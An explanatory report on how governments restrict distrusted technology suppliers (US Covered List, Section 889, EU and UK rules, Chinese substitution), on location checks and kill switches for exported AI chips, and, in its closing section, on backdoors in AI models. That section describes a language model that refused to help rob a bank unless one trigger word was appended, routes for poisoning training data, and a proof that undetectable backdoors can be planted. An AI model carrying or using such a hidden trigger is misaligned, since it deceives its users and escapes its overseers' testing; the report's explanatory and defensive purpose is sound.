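In 2020 the US Congress provided $1.9 billion to help smaller telephone companies replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission approved claims of about $4.98 billion but could at first pay only about 40% of that amount. Some companies warned that they would have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. Because the original budget fell so far short, a buyer should be cautious about early estimates of what a ban will cost.

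In July 2020 the British government estimated that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. BT expected to keep its own costs within £500 million, the same figure it had given in January for the milder restriction. Companies had until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment, and some of it would have needed replacing by then anyway. A ban on new purchases that lets old equipment wear out is cheaper than immediate removal, but it leaves the risk there longer.

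Exclusion also reduces competition. Five companies make most of the world's mobile network equipment, and without Huawei and ZTE a buyer can choose mainly between Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. In a 2019 study that Huawei paid for, Oxford Economics estimated that excluding one major supplier would raise the cost of building 5G networks by 8% to 29%, depending on the country. Huawei had an interest in a high figure, but it is hard to dispute that exclusion raises costs. A country with only two suppliers left is also more exposed if one fails or has a serious vulnerability.

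A ban can leave products that are still in use without security updates. When the United States banned Kaspersky's products, it also prohibited the company from updating existing American customers' software after 29 September 2024. Anyone who kept using the antivirus software after that date no longer received updates to protect against new threats. A government can avoid this by allowing updates until owners have replaced the product, but the supplier then keeps the update channel that the government was worried about.

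## How governments turn the judgement into rules

A government that distrusts a supplier has to write a rule that a purchasing officer or a customs inspector can apply. The rules in force in early December 2026 restrict named suppliers, whole categories of foreign-made products, certain components, or equipment for a single sector. Hardly any require proof that a product contains a backdoor. European officials use the term "high-risk suppliers" for companies that a government restricts because of who could control them, regardless of what anyone has found in their products.

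### Rules that name suppliers

The best-known American purchasing rule is Section 889 of the defence act for 2019. It names five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019 federal agencies may not buy systems that depend on these companies' equipment. Since August 2020 they also may not sign contracts with companies that use it, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract. An engineering firm with a Huawei switch in its office could therefore lose the chance to design an army barracks. The rule exempts services such as roaming, where calls pass through another company's network, and equipment that can neither redirect nor read users' data.

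Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to government contracts.

Congress has to pass a new law each time it names a supplier in this way. A second act from 2018 gave the government a general power to exclude suppliers. A council of federal agencies can recommend excluding a supplier from future purchases or removing its products from existing systems. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond. The secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defence or the director of national intelligence can then order the exclusion or removal, which the supplier can challenge in a federal appeals court. The power applies to suppliers from any country. The first published order, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software.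 In 2026 the Pentagon used supply-chain powers against an American company, Anthropic.

Purchasing rules leave private buyers free to choose, but the Covered List goes further. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, maintains this list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), the FCC can add to it only with either a determination from a national security agency, a group of agencies with security expertise or the Commerce Department, or an entry in a defence act. The first list, from March 2021, took its five suppliers from Section 889. The FCC added Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone companies in 2022.

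At first a listing mainly meant that telephone companies could not spend federal subsidies on the equipment. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped approving new models. That amounts to a ban on selling them, because almost any device that emits radio energy, even unintentionally, needs FCC approval before anyone may import or market it.

Previously approved models stayed on sale until June 2026, when the FCC banned the import and marketing of those whose suppliers had joined the list by 2024. This closed what *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) described as a loophole. Its publisher, FDD, is a Washington think tank that had argued for the ban. Owners may keep using equipment they already have. Small installers objected, including one with $500,000 worth of Hikvision stock. The FCC answered in *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously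 Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) that such losses did not outweigh national security, and that no commenter had disputed the security concerns.

For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the ban covers only certain uses, such as policing, government buildings and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. A shop may still buy an approved Hikvision camera to watch its shelves. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's 2022 rules but found its definition of critical infrastructure "unjustifiably broad". The FCC adopted a new definition in July 2026. Hikvision has challenged the 2025 order that made the June ban possible, and that case was still pending when the ban was announced.

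### Rules against everything made abroad

In December 2025 the FCC began to list products by where they are made, whoever makes them.

| Category | Listed | What the entry covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical parts | 22 December 2025 | Foreign-produced drones, and parts such as motors, batteries and controllers | Models on a Pentagon list and products with enough American content, both until 1 January 2028; toy drones |
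| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | Networking devices mainly for homes, which customers can install themselves | Routers used only in industry, large organisations or the armed forces |
| Advanced robots | 28 July 2026 | Mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 2 kilograms | Fixed industrial robots, medical devices, cars |
| Power inverters | 28 July 2026, narrowed on 20 August | Inverters that feed the public grid and have, or can accept, a communications part | Inverters with enough American content or eligible for a tax credit |

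In each category, a maker can also ask for conditional approval, which exempts its products for a limited time. The robot entry covers much more than humanoids. According to LexBlog's *FCC Restricts Imports of New Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), it seems to include robotic vacuum cleaners, pool cleaners and lawn mowers.

The drone entry is stricter on two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel, and lists all their communications and video surveillance equipment. Congress had told the FCC to list them by 23 December 2025 unless a national security agency decided otherwise, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. This reversed the usual burden of proof, because the companies would be listed even if no agency examined them. A group of agencies did include them in its determination,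 and the FCC acted a day before the deadline. DJI complained that the government had not revealed what information the decision was based on.

The White House convenes the agencies that make these determinations. The FCC does not re-examine their findings and usually updates the list on the next business day, according to *Tip of the Spear* by Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight. They say the government prefers this tool to others because it reaches most electronics, is fast, allows exceptions and is hard to fight in court. The FCC has argued that a company must first appeal to the full commission, so judges may not consider the substance of a challenge for a long time. Goel and colleagues expect further categories, possibly including networked medical devices and the cellular modules that connect machines to the internet.

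All four entries block only new models. Shops may keep importing and selling models the FCC approved before the listing, and owners may keep their devices. An FCC (2026) fact sheet on robots and inverters says the listing does not affect purchases by the federal government. Federal agencies must follow other laws, such as Section 889, so this rule does not directly protect some of the country's most security-critical buyers.

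### When is a router foreign?

A router counts as foreign-produced if any major stage of its production takes place abroad, including design, development, manufacturing and assembly. The place of final assembly does not settle the question, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam is foreign, and so is one designed in Taiwan and assembled in Texas. Foreign components alone do not make a router foreign, according to the National Law Review. This exception matters because Hively (2026), in *There Isn't A Single Consumer Wi-Fi Router That Is 100% American-Made*, found no router without foreign components.

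An inverter avoids the listing if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, or more than 75% from 2029. Cost is a poor measure of control over the device, because a communications module is cheap compared with the rest of the inverter, so an inverter could pass the test with a Chinese module inside.

To get a conditional approval for a router, the maker applies to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. It must disclose its owners and directors, where each component comes from, and who is responsible for software updates. It must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with deadlines and planned investments. An approval lasts up to 18 months and can cover a company's whole range. The American companies Netgear, Adtran and Amazon received approvals in April 2026, and the Taiwanese company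 Asus obtained one for all its consumer routers, as Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, most successful applicants for drones and routers come from the United States or allied countries.

The information about owners, components and updates is directly relevant to who could control a router. But the requirements Morgan Lewis lists do not include a security test or a promise to supply patches for a set number of years.

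### Patches that depend on a waiver

The router listing nearly had the perverse effect of stopping makers from patching foreign-produced routers already in American homes. In October 2025 the FCC had barred makers from using its simplified procedures to modify equipment on the Covered List, and a firmware update can count as a modification. When all foreign-produced routers joined the list five months later, this rule would have covered their updates too.

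The FCC waived the rule for routers on the day of the listing, but only until 1 March 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* that blocking security updates would seem to contradict the purpose of the listing, though the deadline might push makers to move production. In May 2026 the FCC extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to software changes that need more paperwork. It explained its reasons in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), where it also promised to propose making the exception permanent. Drones have the same waiver, and inverters and robots received a similar one in July.

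The listing has therefore not blocked security patches so far. But many routers on sale today will still be in use in 2029, and their owners depend on a waiver that the FCC could let expire. The waiver also leaves foreign makers in control of the update channel, as would any ban that allows updates. The FCC's choice is still sensible, but an origin rule can do little about products that people already own.

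Changes to hardware need separate permission. Without it, an approved router becomes an unapproved device if its maker has to replace a scarce chip. Since May the FCC has granted one-year waivers for such cases, and in October it granted the first one for a robot.

### Components from a listed supplier

Until recently, a company on the Covered List could still sell its chips to other manufacturers. The FCC closed this gap in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), and the rule took effect on 13 October 2026. It covers "logic-bearing" hardware, which broadly means parts that process data. The FCC now refuses to approve a device containing such a part if it would refuse the same device from the part's maker. For example, Huawei may not sell a new dashboard camera in the United States, so an American company may not sell a new one with a Huawei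 processor.

The FCC first used the rule on 22 October, against a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera, both with chips from the Huawei subsidiary HiSilicon. According to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026), the FCC said that HiSilicon advertises its chips for surveillance and face detection, and FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the devices potential spyware. Smalley reports no hidden function in either device, and face detection is an advertised feature of many cameras.

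The rule applies only to parts from suppliers named on the list and from their subsidiaries and affiliates, not to all foreign-made parts. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that no complete list of these companies exists, so manufacturers have to work out which ones count.

Starting with chips makes good technical sense because buyers can hardly inspect them and every other layer depends on them. But the rule does not yet cover software or firmware, according to Cooley's *FCC Expands Restrictions on Covered List Equipment and Supply Chains* (2026). A listed supplier could therefore still write the firmware for another company's camera, and firmware is much easier than a chip to change after the sale. The FCC has asked for comments on including software.

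### An emergency order for the power grid

Executive Order 14420, issued on 26 August 2026, relies instead on the wide powers over foreign transactions that an American president gains by declaring a national emergency. President Trump declared one and prohibited the purchase or installation of foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid. The order covers power stations, substations, control rooms and transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more, as well as software and firmware that foreign governments could reach (Greig, 2026, *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*). Household solar inverters feed lines with much lower voltages, so the FCC's listing is the more relevant rule for them.

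Officials have 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to write the rules under the order and decide which countries need particular scrutiny. They will also publish a list of approved equipment and suppliers. Until then, a power company cannot be sure how the government will treat a German transformer compared with a Chinese one. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, but President Biden suspended it on his first day in office, so utilities have reason to wonder how long this one will last.

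Unlike the FCC's listings, the order deals with equipment that is already installed. Agencies must find the risky items and plan how to isolate, monitor or replace them, and they may impose conditions on their use after considering whether replacements are available. Agencies can therefore contain the risk where a ban would be impractical.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has so far left most of these decisions to its members. In January 2020 they agreed on a 5G toolbox, a set of non-binding recommendations for governments to assess how easily a supplier's home state could interfere with it, keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network, and make sure that telephone companies do not depend on one supplier. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 members had used such restrictions on high-risk suppliers. In July 2024 Germany's telephone companies agreed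 with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and the two suppliers' management software from the rest by the end of 2029.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make such restrictions compulsory. The Commission could identify countries that raise security concerns and list high-risk suppliers under their control. Mobile phone companies would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from the key parts of their networks, and similar restrictions could follow in other critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law. Huawei objected that the proposal would exclude suppliers for their country of origin instead of judging them by evidence and technical standards.

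Britain has a binding rule, but it covers only telephone companies. Under a 2021 act, a minister can designate a supplier and tell these companies how to treat its equipment, if this is necessary for national security and proportionate. In October 2022 the government sent 35 companies such directions about Huawei. They had to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks by the end of 2023 and must remove it from 5G altogether by the end of 2027. A company that disobeys can be fined up to a tenth of its turnover. Other buyers, such as hospitals and shops, may still use Huawei equipment.

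China has been replacing foreign technology in state systems for years, often under rules that it does not publish. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on a directive known as Document 79, which required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials showed it to executives but did not let them make copies. The government has also publicly instructed its offices to prefer computers with "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The first official lists of these, from December 2023, contained only Chinese products and left out Intel, AMD and Microsoft Windows. Since January 2026, domestic products have had a 20% price advantage in government tenders. Regulators can also exclude a single supplier from critical infrastructure after a security review, as they did with Micron in 2023.

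Chinese officials accuse the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Their complaint would be more convincing if China published the evidence for its own exclusions. A foreign supplier can at least read the FCC's determination and take the agency to court, but it may never see the Chinese directive that led a customer to stop buying its products.

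### What the American government published as proof

The FCC (2026) attached a written determination to its announcement of the router listing. One reason it gives is that the country depends on foreign routers, so a halt in supply could disrupt the economy and national defence. The other is that attackers could use insecure routers to disrupt critical infrastructure. The determination cites the president's National Security Strategy, NIST guidance on router security, official warnings about Chinese hacking groups, and newspaper reports about the router brand TP-Link. None of these sources describes a backdoor that a manufacturer is known to have built into a home router.

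The FCC's announcement also words one claim more strongly than the evidence allows. The determination warns against giving foreign actors "potential built-in backdoors" to American homes, but the announcement leaves out "potential" while presenting the sentence as a quotation.

One of its arguments is that hackers used foreign-produced routers in the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon campaigns. But nearly all consumer routers are made abroad. If 98% of the routers in American homes are foreign-produced, about 98% of the hacked ones should be too, even if foreign routers are no easier to hack than American ones. The fraction in the formula for weighing evidence is then 1, so this argument should not change anyone's opinion of foreign routers.

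The determinations on inverters and robots mostly describe what could happen, such as foreign firms turning inverters off or attackers taking control of robots. Better evidence was available for robots, since independent researchers had found an undisclosed remote tunnel in Unitree's robot dog. That finding is a strong argument against buying from Unitree, but it offers little evidence about robots from Japan or Germany. The White House did not answer Greig's question about what had prompted the grid order.

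Hikvision made the same criticism of the FCC's October 2025 order, saying it was "not based on any product-specific evidence", according to *US Tightens Restrictions on Chinese Telecom Gear*. The company has a financial interest, but the description also fits the published determination on routers. A defender of the rules can reply that no inspection can rule out a backdoor, so a government that waited for proof might wait until a war. That is a fair reason to act on a judgement about a supplier and its government, but it is much harder to apply to every supplier in every foreign country. The agencies may also have secret evidence, which outsiders cannot weigh.

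### Would these rules have stopped the attackers?

An origin rule would have done little against the best-known attacks. The router listing does not require anyone to replace outdated routers like those Volt Typhoon hijacked, and if it makes new models scarcer or more expensive, some households will keep old ones longer. Salt Typhoon broke into professional equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the listing excludes equipment used only by large organisations, even though hackers had attacked such equipment in some of the campaigns the determination cites.

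Rules about security features address the flaws that these attackers used more directly. Since April 2024 Britain has banned default passwords that are the same on every device and required makers to tell buyers how long they will supply security updates. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Both laws apply equally to domestic and foreign products. They would not stop a maker that wanted to betray its customers, so governments still need to judge suppliers, but the break-ins that investigators have documented rarely depended on a maker's deliberate help.

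Origin rules make more sense as protection against supply cutoffs and wartime sabotage. A factory in Ohio can keep making routers if a foreign government stops exports, and American courts have power over the people who run it. But a rule aimed at these dangers could distinguish a country that might cut off supplies in a war from an ally that would probably share them.

### Security or industrial policy?

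The American rules openly serve both security and industrial policy. The router determination begins with the aim of ending dependence on other countries for essential goods, and Goel and colleagues describe the FCC as the "tip of the spear" of security-driven industrial policy. A foreign maker with a well-secured router but no plan for an American factory is unlikely to get conditional approval.

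The treatment of inverters shows how the two aims can merge. In August 2026 a notice from the FCC (2026) exempted inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit. The Pentagon argued mainly that Congress and the president had already decided to treat these inverters as domestic products. The tax rules exclude products made with material help from certain prohibited foreign entities, so they have some connection to security, but the exemption did not require anyone to examine an inverter. Another change in the notice was more closely tied to risk. It removed inverters that cannot connect to the public grid, because a fault in one of them would have only local effects.

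The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wants the FCC to concentrate on identifiable threats. It estimates that the agency's actions in 2026 will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the proposed rules are also adopted. The association represents companies that would bear part of this cost, so its figures deserve the same caution as Huawei's estimates of what exclusion costs. On its website Project DISCO, the association also argues that equipment from a close ally does not carry the same risk as equipment from an adversary. That argument is sound, at least where an adversary controls neither the maker nor its updates.

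The government has one good reason to cover all countries. If it banned only routers made in China, a Chinese company could assemble them in Vietnam and keep control of the firmware. But a rule can address this evasion directly if it is based on who controls the product. The Czech warning of 2025 takes this approach, with criteria based on where the data goes and who administers the equipment. The FCC already collects much of this information when a maker applies for a conditional approval, and could use it to clear low-risk suppliers without requiring them to build a factory.

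In September 2026, Carr said the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). One way to check this would be to count the American routers that hackers control. The network linked to Volt Typhoon will shrink when owners patch or replace the hijacked devices, but the router listing doesn't require them to.

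## AI chips: location checks, remote disabling and buyers' trust

The Covered List and similar rules protect a country from products it imports, but with AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, the United States also worries about its exports. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. These controls are hard to enforce because a buyer in another country can resell the chips to China without Nvidia or the government finding out.

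Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send AI chips to China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts the chips' value at $2.5 billion. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the real servers had allegedly already gone to China, so the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with the maker's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The case made proposals for a check that relies on the chip itself more urgent.

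### Reporting, licensing and disabling

A control built into a chip could have any of three functions, which give the exporting country very different amounts of power.

| Function | How it works | What the exporter can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip answers a query, and a server estimates how far away it is | Learn roughly where the chip is |
| Licensing | The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence | Slow or stop the chip by not renewing the licence |
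| Remote disabling | The chip shuts down when it receives a signed command | Stop the chip at a chosen moment |

Refusing to renew a licence has the same effect as a kill switch, only later. If licences last 90 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly over that period, half of the chips will stop within 45 days of renewals ending. An owner can block a kill switch command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a licensed chip stops unless it receives a new licence. A failure at the office that issues licences could therefore stop every honest owner's chips.

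A single chip can also combine these functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that works out its own location and restricts its operation if it is in a forbidden area. Buyers of a chip with a "location check" should therefore ask what happens if the chip fails the check.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could report its position from satellite signals, but a smuggler can fake those. Most proposals measure how long the chip takes to answer:

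1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts this time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

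greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cable detours and the time it needs to sign add to the round trip. Four milliseconds of such delays would make the estimate 400 kilometres too large.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds to reply to the server. If the chip replies in 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Sanya.

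If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 30 milliseconds, the exporter learns very little, because the chip could be in Malaysia or southern China, which are both within 3,000 kilometres. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that whoever runs the computer can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. If a chip were smuggled from Malaysia to China, the exporter would notice that it no longer proved it was in Malaysia, but could not tell that it was in China. A slow connection or a chip in storage would look the same, so somebody would still have to investigate.

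The 200-kilometre figure also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious exporter would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The method is least useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

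The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it a smuggler could leave any computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could still do this, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also cannot show who is using a chip. Location checks will be correct even if a Chinese company is renting computing time in Malaysia over the internet.

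### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then worked to attach it to the annual defence bill.

They had nearly succeeded by early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would also ban exports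 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences would cover rented computing time, which location checks miss. None of this was law as of 8 December, though the House could vote that week.

In June 2026 the act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version that is milder than the act's reputation suggests, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips, but the mechanism would not have to be in the chip. Regular inspections would qualify, as would a delay check run by software or firmware, or statements from a reliable American company that it still controls the chips. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and certain other conditions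 were met.

The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (restricting a chip by location) or physical changes to hardware, but it does not forbid a kill switch. After further study, the department could demand "enhanced" mechanisms for later exports. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have made the department study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, but the June 2026 text dropped that clause. A plain prohibition on kill switches would protect foreign buyers better than the current wording.

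Some critics consider the act too weak, while others doubt that its requirements are feasible. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the deadlines are far too long and points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

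The claim that tracking may be infeasible looks weak. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. A demonstration on cooperative computers can't show whether such checks would stop a determined smuggler.

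### China questions Nvidia about the H20

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

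The legislators did have these plans, but their bill concerned future chips and is not evidence about the H20. The regulator published no code, circuit or test result, so its accusation is at step 1 of the evidence scale.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed partly to policymakers in Washington. He argued that a kill switch built into hardware is a permanent flaw that the owner cannot control and that hackers would try to exploit. He rejected the comparison with remote locks on phones because owners choose to use those.

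Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held spare keys to. The project failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected. It supports his point about trust better than his point about hackers, because the best-known flaw let users escape government access and did not let intruders in. The takeover of Juniper's firewalls is stronger evidence for his point about hackers.

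Nvidia's denial is credible because the company would risk billions of dollars in sales by lying, although a secret government order could leave it little choice. The denial is hard to check because inspectors cannot rule out a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips, in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves. This practice gave Chinese buyers better grounds for suspicion than the bill did. The trackers were meant to catch smugglers and were not part of Nvidia's chips, but secretly adding them to shipments was still interdiction.

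### How China's position changed

In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported. According to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies in September to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Nvidia's H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

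In January 2026 China changed course and allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. This makes it less likely that officials had found a kill switch in the H20. They may have accepted some risk in private companies' data centres that they would not accept in state ones, which would be reasonable. But officials were also trying to build up Chinese chipmakers while the technology companies still needed Nvidia's performance, and the government had been replacing other foreign technology for years. The fall in H20 sales is therefore weak evidence that fear of backdoors drives customers away.

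China still opposes the American plans, and in July 2026 it denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Is a disclosed control a backdoor?

Supporters of location checks argue, correctly, that a function is not a backdoor if the law describes it, it does only one thing and outsiders can audit it. But a disclosed kill switch still lets somebody else turn off the owner's computers, and knowing about it in advance would not help a hospital or an army if that happened.

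Opponents rightly reply that somebody can take over any such function, but the harm depends on what the function can do. An intruder who controls a location check could learn roughly where chips are, or make honest owners look like smugglers. With the signing key for a kill switch, an intruder could shut down data centres around the world. Reber's argument is therefore very strong against kill switches but much weaker against a check that can only sign random numbers.

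The two sides also disagree about how the act would affect sales. Opponents fear that the mere possibility of American control will push buyers towards Chinese chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly, which also sends customers to China, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With checks, it argues, the government could safely approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia. Nobody has good evidence yet about which effect would be larger. It probably depends on the buyer, because a company that cannot get any advanced chips has more reason to accept a check than one that can buy them freely.

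The act would apply only to chips outside the United States, so only foreign owners would be subject to it. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Foreign governments may object to that record even if they have no complaint about the chip.

### Which design answers which objection

| Objection | Design that would answer it | What would remain |
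|---|---|---|
| The check reveals too much about the owner | The chip measures its own distance and proves only that it is in a permitted area | The seller's records, which a government can demand |
| An intruder could shut down the chips | A location check with no connection to any function that slows or stops the chip | False or stolen location data |
| The maker could add a kill switch later | Owners approve each firmware update and compare it with published source code | Hidden circuits in the chip |
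| One stolen key could stop every chip | Several independent parties must sign each shutdown command | Collusion, or one government that controls all the parties |
| Buyers distrust any control inside the chip | Unannounced inspections and no change to the chip | High cost, and fake servers |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the first design. The chip contacts the server without identifying itself, calculates its distance from the server and signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowed area". The exporter learns nothing more precise about the chip's location.

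A location check that cannot affect the chip's operation, with firmware that buyers can inspect, would meet most of the objections to the Chip Security Act. No comparable design exists for licensing or remote disabling, because their purpose is to give someone the power to stop the chip. Requiring several signatures makes theft and error less likely, but it does not reassure a buyer who fears the exporting government. Such a buyer can run the chip without any outside connection, which blocks shutdown commands and reveals whether the chip depends on a licence that expires. But a disconnected chip cannot respond to a location check, so the exporter would have to send an inspector to find out whether the chip had been smuggled or a cautious army was keeping it offline.

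## Hidden behaviour in AI models and how far it can be detected

An AI model can have a backdoor even if the chip it runs on does not. A backdoor in a model is behaviour that someone deliberately trained into it and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a word, a topic, a date or a mark in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves like one without a backdoor and passes the same tests.

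*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a language model that refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the same request ended with one unusual word. Other researchers had planted this backdoor for a 2024 competition in which teams tried to find the word.

### Billions of numbers and no source code

Programmers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a huge collection of examples. These weights, rather than hand-written rules, determine how the model behaves. An inspector can read the training program but will find nothing in it about the unusual word in the bank request. The backdoor exists only as a pattern in weights that also produce the model's normal behaviour, and nobody can yet read such patterns the way a reviewer reads source code.

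Rebuilding the product from its source is the best check on ordinary software, but it is also less useful for AI models. Retraining a large model would cost about as much as the original training, and if the backdoor came from the training data, the retrained model would have it too. A digital fingerprint of the file can show that a buyer received the model the developer published, but this only protects against tampering between the developer and the buyer.

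A model's developer could plant a backdoor, as could an employee with access to the training data or the weights. A contractor who supplies example answers could include harmful ones. Anyone can publish text on the web, where developers collect much of their training data, or download an open-weight model, alter it and offer the copy to others.

It is harder to tell who planted a backdoor in an AI model than in a chip or a router. A nonsense word that reliably makes a model misbehave would be good evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, which is step 4 on the evidence scale. But that person might be a stranger whose web pages the developer collected as training data, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

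Models can also acquire triggers by accident. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because every cow in its training data is on grass. An attacker could exploit such an association, but it is a vulnerability rather than a backdoor because nobody planted it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" in the company's own models as low. This category seems to include a backdoor planted by an insider. Customers cannot check the rating by inspecting the models' weights, because Anthropic does not publish them.

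### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on every sample the bank tries, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

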